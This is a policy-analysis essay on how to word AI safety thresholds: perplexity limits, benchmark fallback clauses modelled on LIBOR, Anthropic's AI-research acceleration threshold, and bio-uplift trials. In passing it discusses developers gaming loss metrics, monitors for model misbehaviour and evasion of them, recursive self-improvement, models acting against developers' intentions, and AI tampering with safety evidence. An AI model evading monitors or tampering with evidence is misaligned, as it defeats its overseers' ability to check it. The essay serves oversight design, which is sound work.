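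Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone".

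Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a broader version. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they want evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each limit.

A limit of 0.7 needs several additions to be exact. The drafter has to name the base of the logarithm, because 0.7 means a perplexity of about 2.01 with natural logarithms and 1.62 with base 2. The drafter also has to specify the test text. According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI measured its 13 models on a fixed set taken from its own codebase, so no competitor can run the same test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that OpenAI admits the set is small.

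The way a company divides text into tokens can also change the score without changing the model's skill. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Two models that find a passage equally predictable might each have a total loss of 1,200. A model that divides the passage into 1,300 tokens has an average loss of about 0.92, while one that divides it into 1,800 averages about 0.67 and appears to have crossed the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a third party could easily make a shared set of text for every company. The third party would have to keep that text out of the companies' training data.

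### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the data but raised three objections to using loss as a limit. His main objection is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. He compared OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, and Faisal gives the numbers.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
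|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Outsiders cannot check the scores because the index is Anthropic's own, but OpenAI's graph supports the same point. Mowshowitz noticed that the graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

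Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Drafters can therefore use a low loss to justify a precaution, but they should not excuse a developer from one because its model's loss is high.

His second objection is that the measure would be very easy to game. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) summarises the argument that a developer could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that, but some cases are less clear, because a company might change its model's tokens, or train the model to predict several tokens at once, for ordinary technical reasons.

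Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. That makes his fear plausible, but it doesn't show how much a limit would change companies' methods.

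According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki had already acknowledged the omission of later training and the difficulty of comparing companies, and he never proposed using perplexity alone. They support the proposal despite its faults because they think it would slow the growth of AI capabilities and set a baseline standard that companies could improve over time. They also note that Pachocki did not name an adjudicator.

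The condition for ending the limit is less exact than the condition for starting it. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If a company announces such a successor, its competitors may dispute that it is good enough. A drafter would therefore need a measurement source for the milestone as well, such as a test in which the monitor must catch a set share of planted sabotage attempts.

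Kaplan prefers to combine loss with a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants auditors inside the companies to verify the figures. The added measures are more closely related to the danger than loss is, but they bring back the questions about tools, attempts and scoring that perplexity mostly avoids. The combination would probably make a better set of triggers only if those details were specified first.

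### Capability indices and human trials

An index combines many benchmarks into one score, so it can still be used if any one of them is lost. The Epoch Capabilities Index and similar measures estimate a difficulty for each test and an ability for each model. In the simplest form, a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a model one unit higher has a 73% chance.

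The units are arbitrary. In its study of acceleration, Epoch AI scaled a mathematics index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150. Because the calculation estimates abilities and difficulties together, new results can also shift the scores of old models. A trigger at "155 on the index" therefore needs to specify an edition and a date. A model can also reach 155 by improving at mathematics or programming without becoming more dangerous in biology.

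Human uplift trials have the closest link to harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a trial in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without, and testers compare the two groups' success rates. This is almost exactly what a threshold about helping novices is meant to capture, but recruiting people and running a laboratory takes months. Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* appeared in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. A trial therefore works better as a check on a faster test than as the trigger itself.

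### How contracts survived the end of LIBOR

Banks have had to replace a measurement source used in loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an average of the interest rates at which a panel of large banks said they could borrow from one another. Regulators found that several banks had manipulated the rates they submitted, and banks were doing less and less of the lending that LIBOR was meant to measure. In 2017 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced that it would no longer compel banks to submit rates after 2021.

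Old contracts were designed to handle a LIBOR outage of a few days, not its permanent end. Standard derivatives terms required the party doing the calculations to ask several major banks for quotes. That could work during a computer failure, but banks had no reason to keep quoting a discontinued rate for years. Many bonds used the last published rate instead, which would have turned a variable interest rate into a fixed one for the rest of the bond's life.

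A fallback clause is a provision that names a replacement. In October 2020 the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade body that writes the standard terms for derivatives, published a protocol with better fallbacks. If two firms both signed it, it added those fallbacks to all the existing covered contracts between them at once. For dollar contracts, the replacement was SOFR, a rate calculated from actual overnight loans backed by US government debt.

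The protocol took effect if LIBOR ceased to be published or if the regulator announced that the rate no longer represented the market it was supposed to measure. Without the second trigger, a contract could have stayed tied to an unrepresentative rate. The administrator kept publishing a three-month dollar LIBOR, calculated with a formula, until September 2024, fifteen months after the banks stopped contributing.

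SOFR is usually lower than LIBOR, because an overnight loan with security is less risky than a three-month loan without it. Simply replacing LIBOR with SOFR would have moved money from lenders to borrowers. The protocol therefore added a fixed spread, equal to the median difference between the two rates over five years. For three-month dollar LIBOR the spread was 0.26161 percentage points, or about $6,500 a quarter on a $10 million loan. It became final on 5 March 2021, more than two years before most dollar contracts switched.

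Setting the spread by a formula based on past data mattered more than the exact figure. It meant nobody had to negotiate the spread on the day of the switch, when each side would have known which number favoured it.

### A fallback clause for a saturated benchmark

Much like LIBOR after the banks left, SWE-bench Verified in 2026 still produced a number, but the number no longer meant what it had. A regulator pointed out the problem with LIBOR, whereas the problem with SWE-bench Verified was pointed out by OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it measured. OpenAI may have had good reasons, but a drafter should not let a developer retire the test used to hold it to its commitment.

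Unlike an interest rate, a benchmark can also saturate. If every new model scores above the threshold, the trigger has been met for all of them, but a developer may call the benchmark saturated and ask for a harder one, escaping the precautions just as they begin to apply. The fallback clause therefore has to keep earlier findings in force even if the benchmark is replaced.

For the invented hacking commitment, the clause could read:

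> The measurement source is version 1 of the institute's list of twenty programs. Version 2 replaces it if the institute stops running version 1, if the institute announces that version 1 no longer measures the ability to break into widely used software, or if models from three developers each break into eighteen or more of version 1's programs. To set the threshold for version 2, the institute runs version 2 on the five most recent models that broke into between one and ten programs on version 1. It subtracts each model's version 2 score from its version 1 score and finds the median difference. The new threshold is three minus that median, rounded down, but never less than one. The institute publishes the new threshold before testing any other model on version 2. Until the institute publishes it, the developer treats each new model as having met the condition. A model that met the condition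 on version 1 still meets it.

Suppose the five models broke into 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9 programs on the old list and 1, 1, 3, 4 and 6 on the new one. The differences are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, so the median is 2 and the threshold falls from three programs to one. The model that broke into three programs on the old list broke into one on the new list, so it meets the condition on both.

This median is cruder than ISDA's spread because it comes from five models instead of five years of daily rates. The gap between two tests may also be small for weak models and large for strong ones, so the clause leaves out models that scored above ten. Once a model breaks into nearly every program on the old list, its score is little help in deciding where a threshold of three belongs on the new one.

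The rule for the waiting period is hard on a developer, who cannot make the institute work faster. The institute can reduce the problem by building version 2 while version 1 still separates weak models from strong ones. Developers also have to keep their older models available for testing, because nobody can calculate the median if a company has deleted the only models that scored between one and ten.

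## Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace of AI progress

If no test measures a danger well, a drafter may have to rely on a general standard. Anthropic did this in its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better systems, which help build still better ones, until progress is too fast for people to check the results. Anthropic rewrote the threshold four times between October 2024 and July 2026. In November 2026, it told investors that it had met the latest version. In a safety report dated one day earlier, it had said that its newest model did not meet it.

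### From "dramatic acceleration" to two years in one

Anthropic's October 2024 policy set one threshold that a model would meet by either fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher or causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling means growth in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms.

In an appendix, Anthropic defined a "dramatic" acceleration as a year with as much growth in the effective compute of leading models as two average years from 2018 to 2024. It estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year in that period. Two years of such growth is 35 × 35 = 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000-fold.

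The policy also had an easier early test. Anthropic would treat a model as below the threshold as long as it could not do a wide range of programming tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This test worked only while models failed the tasks, because passing them did not show how a model affected the pace of research. Anthropic named no comparable test for the threshold itself.

Readers of the 2024 text could also dispute how much security a model needed. The text set the same minimum standard for automating a junior researcher and for dramatically accelerating AI development, although Anthropic expected to need more, especially for dramatic acceleration. In March 2025 the company split the threshold in two. The lower threshold, for automating a junior researcher, required protection against thieves without government backing. The upper one, for dramatic acceleration, required at least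 a standard meant to stop governments from stealing a model. The split, which Anthropic kept in May 2025, made clear that the weaker protection was not enough for a model that doubled the pace of AI development.

Version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped the lower threshold and moved the comparison with past years into the main text. Anthropic would now act once it judged a model able to "compress two years" of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers could now see that "dramatic" meant double, so Anthropic could not interpret the word privately. But the new version also replaced effective compute, which had a definition, with "AI progress", and the new wording turned out to have two meanings.

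### Progress or productivity

Suppose a model lets every researcher at a company do two days' work in one. People could still disagree about whether it compresses two years of progress into one. The company's models may not be improving twice as fast, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and the model has not given them any more of it.

Anthropic explained in April 2026 that readers had noticed this ambiguity. It said it had meant the pace of improvement in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers, and it made this explicit in version 3.1. Anthropic described the change as minor on its website, but in the policy's changelog as involving "some substantive changes" to better reflect its intent. The second description is more accurate, because the two readings set very different thresholds.

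A footnote in version 3.1, which Anthropic has kept since, explains how to double a rate of progress. In its example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years of progress into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth. Doubling the yearly multiple instead would give 18-fold growth and set the threshold far too low.

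If computing power still grows only threefold, better algorithms must supply the remaining 27-fold gain. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, that means three ordinary years of algorithmic improvement in one year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much research labour this would take, assuming that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally to finding better algorithms. If the computing power for experiments stays fixed, tripling the pace of discovery takes 3², or nine, times as much labour. Applying her assumption to Anthropic's example gives these figures.

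| Researchers' output | Pace of algorithmic improvement | Growth in effective compute in a year | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | As before | 9-fold | 1 |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 14-fold | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 27-fold | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 81-fold | 2 times |

A model that doubled researchers' output would meet the threshold on the productivity reading, but it would speed up progress by only about a fifth. Cotra acknowledges that the assumption of equal importance is crude. A different assumption would change every row except the first, but the gap between the readings would still be large.

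The difference between the productivity and progress readings also mattered in practice, because Anthropic had reported that its Mythos model made staff about four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, offers one straightforward interpretation of that figure, which is that Anthropic would value the model as much as having employees work four times as fast without any AI, including in meetings and while thinking. The post describes a gain of that size as very unlikely. If the figure was right, however, Anthropic would have been well past the threshold on the productivity reading but still short of it on the progress reading.

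Version 3.1 solved that problem but created another by changing the baseline. It replaced the comparison with 2018 to 2024, a period anyone could look up, with a comparison to the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions" to its research. Nobody can observe that rate, because Anthropic does use AI. The company could also meet the condition without speeding up at all. If progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI, and AI kept it level, the actual pace would be double the baseline.

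In version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, Anthropic said it would not treat the threshold as crossed if overall progress was constant or slowing, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. The threshold was meant to catch the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", and a constant pace might not speed up. Anthropic added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

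### The July 2026 text, clause by clause

Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic determines either that its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five), or that AI progress has undergone "dramatic acceleration", probably because of automated AI research. The first test is demanding, since a single job the models could not do would be enough to fail it. The 2026 dispute was about the second, which has several conditions of its own.

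To meet the condition, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubled rate. If it had to wait until it observed one, it would always be late, because a model's effect on research shows up mainly in the models it helps to build. But the policy doesn't say how likely an expected doubling must be, or by what date, so a 60% chance of doubling by next spring may or may not count. Under a literal reading, a company that felt sure of doubling its pace in 2035 would already have met the condition.

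The threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities". The footnote explains the doubling but not how to measure the rate, and Anthropic names no index. Anthropic also does not specify whose capabilities count. One company can double its own pace while the industry speeds up much less, or the other way round.

The rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate of "extended progress" it has observed "in the absence of significant AI contributions" to AI research. The "in the absence" phrase could apply to both rates or only to the observed one. If it applied only to the observed rate, "the rate we'd expect" would be Anthropic's ordinary forecast, and progress would have to be twice as fast as the company already predicted. That can't be the intention, because Anthropic can also meet the condition by expecting a doubling. Version 3.1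 had attached the phrase to the expected rate alone, which confirms that it now applies to both.

Anthropic defines "extended progress" in another footnote as progress over at least three model generations. This requirement applies only to the historical baseline, so one exceptional release cannot permanently raise the threshold. The text does not specify how long the doubled pace has to last. Anthropic also does not define a generation. Three generations can pass in a few months at the company's 2026 pace if every numbered release counts, but they could take years if only a new family of models counts.

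It must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation rather than to factors such as more staff, more computing power or "general productivity". "Plausible" sets a low standard of proof, which suits a warning. But "general productivity" is hard to separate from automation. If an engineer finishes a job in half the time because Claude wrote the code, Anthropic could call the gain either one.

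Finally, continuing the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could". This change and the added historical baseline both make the threshold harder to meet in the July revision.

A hypothetical example shows how much the baselines matter. A developer measures its models on an index where each point represents the same multiple of effective compute, and compares its current yearly gain with the two baselines.

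| | Current gain | Gain expected without AI | Fastest extended gain without AI | Result under 3.1 | Result under 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas have become harder to find | 24 | 10 | 15 | Passes (2.4 times) | Fails (1.6 times the historical rate) |
| The developer has bought far more chips | 24 | 14 | 10 | Fails (1.7 times) | Fails, though 2.4 times the historical rate |
| AI only offsets a slowdown | 15 | 7 | 15 | Passes (2.1 times) | Fails (no faster than before) |
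| AI clearly speeds up progress | 32 | 10 | 15 | Passes (3.2 times) | Passes (3.2 and 2.1 times) |

The first two developers both improve by 24 points a year. The first passes the doubling test against the rate imagined for a world without AI but fails it against its own historical rate, while the second does the reverse. Using the imagined rate prevents a company from attributing to AI progress that came from buying more chips, and using the historical rate prevents it from announcing runaway progress when nothing has sped up. These results cover only the doubling, so the last developer would still have to meet the conditions about cause and further acceleration.

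The July change is defensible, since a company that is standing still should not meet a threshold for runaway improvement. But more than half of the third developer's progress depends on AI, and its staff may understand less and less of how they get their results, which is dangerous at any pace of progress. Anthropic covers some of this risk with a separate threshold for misaligned systems that a company relies on heavily. A threshold for dependence on AI could also be one of the earlier triggers that Anthropic has considered adding.

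### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its first estimate under the new wording in its August 2026 Risk Report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company still rated the most serious risks as low but saw signs that its models were accelerating research. Anthropic had an internal model that appeared stronger than its best public one and did not plan to release it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) added that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products and systems. AI had sped up research significantly, but Anthropic did not think the pace had doubled yet.

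According to Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". This was the important phrase for the policy. Anthropic was also fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused a speed-up in 2025, but it believed that its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

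That explanation affects two clauses of the threshold. If the speed-up began for other reasons and AI merely sustains it, a strict reader could say that automation did not cause the doubling. On a more natural reading, the clause concerns why progress is fast now, and AI may well be the substantial cause of that. The explanation could also raise the historical baseline. If the faster pace of 2025 owed little to AI and lasted for three model generations, it would be the fastest extended rate without AI, and Anthropic would have to double that rate.

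Anthropic's published estimates of the speed-up rose during the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Anthropic put it at 1.5 times or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 times in a later card for a Haiku model. With unreleased models included, the estimate was about 1.9 times. Few outsiders had predicted this; the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

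Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus had to warn investors about risks. Zinner compared the versions of the prospectus. In the first, filed on 26 October, Anthropic wrote that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after the fact, and that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. In the 2 November version, it conceded that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration in time, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

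### METR's two reports

Three days later METR published two documents. It had reviewed the same part of Anthropic's previous Risk Report in May, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public text after that review. This time METR had access to a private version of the report and a great deal of other internal data.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration.

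"Less than a factor of 2" is true of both 1.97 and 1.2, so readers of the public report could not tell which was closer. Publishing the number would have been better, though the 0.03 difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to matter when the estimate is so uncertain. If the pace was 1.97 times the baseline and still rising, Anthropic could also have met the condition by expecting a doubling, even if it had not observed one.

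METR did not conclude that Anthropic had broken its policy or even that it had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it by 15 July. They could think a crossing unlikely and still call it plausible. The policy does not specify how confident Anthropic has to be, and how a commitment should handle such an estimate is a separate drafting problem.

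METR's second document was a broader assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models in October. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If the baseline were the 9-fold growth in Anthropic's footnote, that interval would mean 17-fold to 729-fold growth in a year. METR concluded that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. It also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears directly on the clause about further acceleration.

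The main evidence outsiders can see is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, applied to Anthropic's models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's article on the assessment, reports that most of the METR staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic was likely improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. That is narrower than "aggregate capabilities", because a model can get much better at tasks with a clear right answer and only a little better at choosing which research problem to work on. The policy does not explain how to combine the two.

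A critic who saw all the evidence might still disagree with Anthropic. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. But the redactions kept outsiders from finding out whether the remaining disagreement was about the data, the baseline or the meaning of the policy.

### Whether the line had been crossed

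Cotra, who works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, published her own view on 6 November. Based on the public report and the policy's text, she thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In her view, capabilities had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the previous year, and AI was probably the large majority of the reason they were still improving at that pace.

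She thought the doubling implied much larger gains for individual researchers. She estimated that a doubled pace would initially require a four- to ninefold increase in labour, and argued that sustaining it would require ever more, because a company that works faster uses up the easy discoveries sooner. She arrived at about tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty, and noted that Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold from internal models. Such self-reports are weak evidence, since people are poor judges of how long a job would have taken them without help, but these roughly agree with a calculation based on the models' measured progress.

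Cotra was judging Anthropic as of early November, with data running to October, while the researchers who leaned the other way were judging it as of 15 July. They could both be right if Anthropic crossed the threshold in between. When a threshold has no date attached, people can argue about whether it "has been crossed" without noticing that they mean different months.

The baseline was a more substantial difference. Cotra compared the latest year with the twelve months before it, while Mowshowitz's summary gives a nineteen-month baseline. A longer period more easily covers the three model generations the policy requires, but averaging over it could give a faster or slower baseline rate. Because the estimates are so close to two, the choice of baseline could decide whether the threshold is met.

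In a second amendment to its prospectus, on 10 November, Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", as quoted by Zinner, not on what it had observed from current models. It deleted the sentence about not having designated any current model, and wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications". Two days later, Zinner wrote that he had found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

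A prospectus is an understandable place to disclose this, because a company that leaves a known risk out of one can face lawsuits from its investors, while its safety policy sets no deadline for announcing that it has met this threshold. An if-then commitment should set such a deadline, so that people who rely on the precautions do not have to learn about a trigger from a document written for investors.

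### How a company can meet the threshold when its newest model does not

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, seems to contradict the prospectus. According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote in the card that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers.

The two statements are compatible because the second route concerns the pace of progress, which is measured across successive models. Suppose a developer's models gained 10 points a year before AI began to help, and progress to the latest model, built with its predecessor's help, was 19 points a year. The observed pace is 1.9 times the baseline. The developer then uses the new model for research, sees early results from its successor and forecasts a gain of 22 points for the coming year. It now expects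 a pace 2.2 times the baseline, so it may have met the threshold, although the latest model has not replaced anybody and its own score does not show a doubling.

Anthropic could not have separated the two so easily under version 3.0, where the condition was whether "a model" could compress two years into one. Version 3.1 bases the condition on how fast the company's models improve rather than on what one model can do, which brings it closer to the danger. But outsiders can no longer check the condition by testing a model, even one they have full access to. They need a series of models, including unreleased ones, and for an expected doubling they also need the company's forecasts, which METR could not publish. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

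Anthropic wrote in the system card that it planned to publish more soon about trends in acceleration. In December, Kaplan said he wanted companies to report several measures, including how much AI speeds up AI research. If Anthropic fixed the method for that measure in advance and let an outside body apply it, the threshold would have the measurement source it lacks.

### What crossing the threshold requires

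In 2025, the upper threshold required security against theft by governments, and Anthropic expected also to need a written case that its models' goals were not dangerous. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's plans for acting on its own are broader but less strict. It plans to complete ambitious security research projects and reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to assess its models' alignment systematically, and to improve its internal attacks on its safeguards until they reveal more weaknesses than outsiders find through its bug bounty programmes. It will report on all of this work, with external review.

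None of these plans has a deadline that starts when Anthropic meets the threshold. According to a footnote, they summarise commitments made elsewhere and add nothing to them. Some were under way before November, since the company had launched its security research projects by April.

The industry-wide recommendations are stricter, but Anthropic has not promised to follow them on its own. Under these recommendations, a developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing its models will not make anyone significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, including users backed by the most powerful governments. The argument should cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. It should also show that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and account for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence.

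Two firmer consequences depend on the term "highly capable". First, if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, at least one outside organisation must review an almost complete version and publish its comments. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, must approve the reviewer, who must have no financial interest in the company. Second, Anthropic makes promises that also depend on its competitors. Besides the one about matching their safety measures, it promises that if it has or will "imminently develop" a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That evidence will be hard to find because OpenAI and Google are close behind or ahead.

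The definition of "highly capable" does not match the threshold. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that "it crosses the threshold" for automated AI research. But Anthropic has determined that its expected rate of progress met the threshold and has said that its newest model did not. On a strict reading, no existing model is highly capable, so a heavily redacted Risk Report on today's models would not need an external review. On a looser reading, every frontier model that contributes to the doubled pace is highly capable, and the next Risk Report, due by about mid-February 2027, would need one. The promise about being in the lead avoids part of the problem, because it covers models that Anthropic will imminently develop.

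The mismatch probably arose in April, when Anthropic rewrote the threshold to be about pace but didn't change the definition of "highly capable", which still applies to a model. Adding one sentence would fix it: "If Anthropic determines that it has met the threshold through the pace of progress, every model that it uses for AI research on or after the date of that determination is highly capable."

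## What the commitment says when evidence is inconclusive

When Anthropic explained its new policy in February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models knew enough to pass most of the tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a model was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high either, because a model may answer hard questions about laboratory work and still be unable to guide a beginner through it.

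Better wording would not have helped much. A threshold of doubling a novice's chance of success would have passed the clairvoyance test, but Anthropic would still have had to run an experiment to find out whether a model met it. That experiment could only have used a harmless substitute, because nobody can let volunteers build a weapon to see if they succeed.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

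Six days before Anthropic's announcement, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public experiment of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but not AI. The 77 in the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The graders did not know who had used a model.

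The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people with models did (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The models may have helped with individual steps. For example, 68.8% of people with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models to finish. They later calculated that, with so few finishers, the experiment had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut a novice's chances by three quarters or multiplied them by two and a half. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that a novice with a model was 1.42 times as likely to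 succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial found no significant help from the models but did not exclude a doubling of the success rate, so a developer and a critic could both cite it truthfully.

The models also changed during the trial. Participants got GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it, and the results came out six months later. If the trial had found that the models helped novices a great deal, stronger successors would presumably help at least as much. But finding little help from the models of 2025 doesn't show that those of 2026 also give little help, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

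### Three rules for one estimate

A drafter can specify in advance how to treat an estimate with an interval. The rule can require the lower end of the interval, the central estimate, or only the upper end to pass the threshold. The table applies these three rules to four estimates, with a threshold of 2. The second row uses roughly the figures from the dispute over Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace of AI progress.

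| Estimate and interval | Lower-end rule | Central rule | Upper-end rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (1.2 to 1.8) | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| 1.9 (1.3 to 3) | Not met | Not met | Met |
| 2.3 (1.6 to 3.3) | Not met | Met | Met |
| 2.6 (2.1 to 3.2) | Met | Met | Met |

Each rule requires a different level of proof. With a 90% interval, the lower-end rule requires a 95% chance that the true figure is above the line, the central rule about 50%, and the upper-end rule 5%. If the estimate of 1.9 is as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is roughly 40%.

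In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic stated that the speed-up was below a factor of 2, so the condition would not be met under the central rule. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* recounts that in the private version, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". That would meet the condition under the upper-end rule.

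Some researchers use the lower-end rule without calling it that. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with a model and some with only a search engine. Experts scored the plans without knowing which were written with a model. The researchers counted a model's help as material only if the difference in scores was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale. The difference also had to appear both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to improve an existing plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard, although experts rated 19% to 69% of the model-assisted work in each field as expert-level instruction.

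A strict standard for statistical significance protects against chance results, which are a real concern when a study compares dozens of scores. But if a safety commitment requires proof of danger, the developer benefits from a weak test, because a study with fewer participants is less likely to produce a significant result. If the commitment instead requires the developer to rule danger out, the developer can drop the precautions only after a precise test has done so.

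The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is a strong example of the first approach. The AI developer Reflection ran a small trial of whether its Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than another company's model, Kimi K3, did. Reflection acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant, that an outlier had affected it, and that nobody had tried the plans in a laboratory. It still concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". A small sample cannot support that conclusion. The trial also compared Beam with another model, so a finding of no difference would be consistent with both models helping a lot. Reflection used the trial as only one input to its risk assessment and has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

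### What a false alarm and a miss cost

The right level of proof depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the model is past the line. Let F be the loss from a false alarm, where the developer takes the precaution and the model is not past the line. Let M be the loss from a miss, where the developer does nothing and the model is past the line. The expected loss is (1 − *p*) × F if the developer acts and *p* × M if it does nothing, so acting has the smaller expected loss when *p* is greater than F / (F + M).

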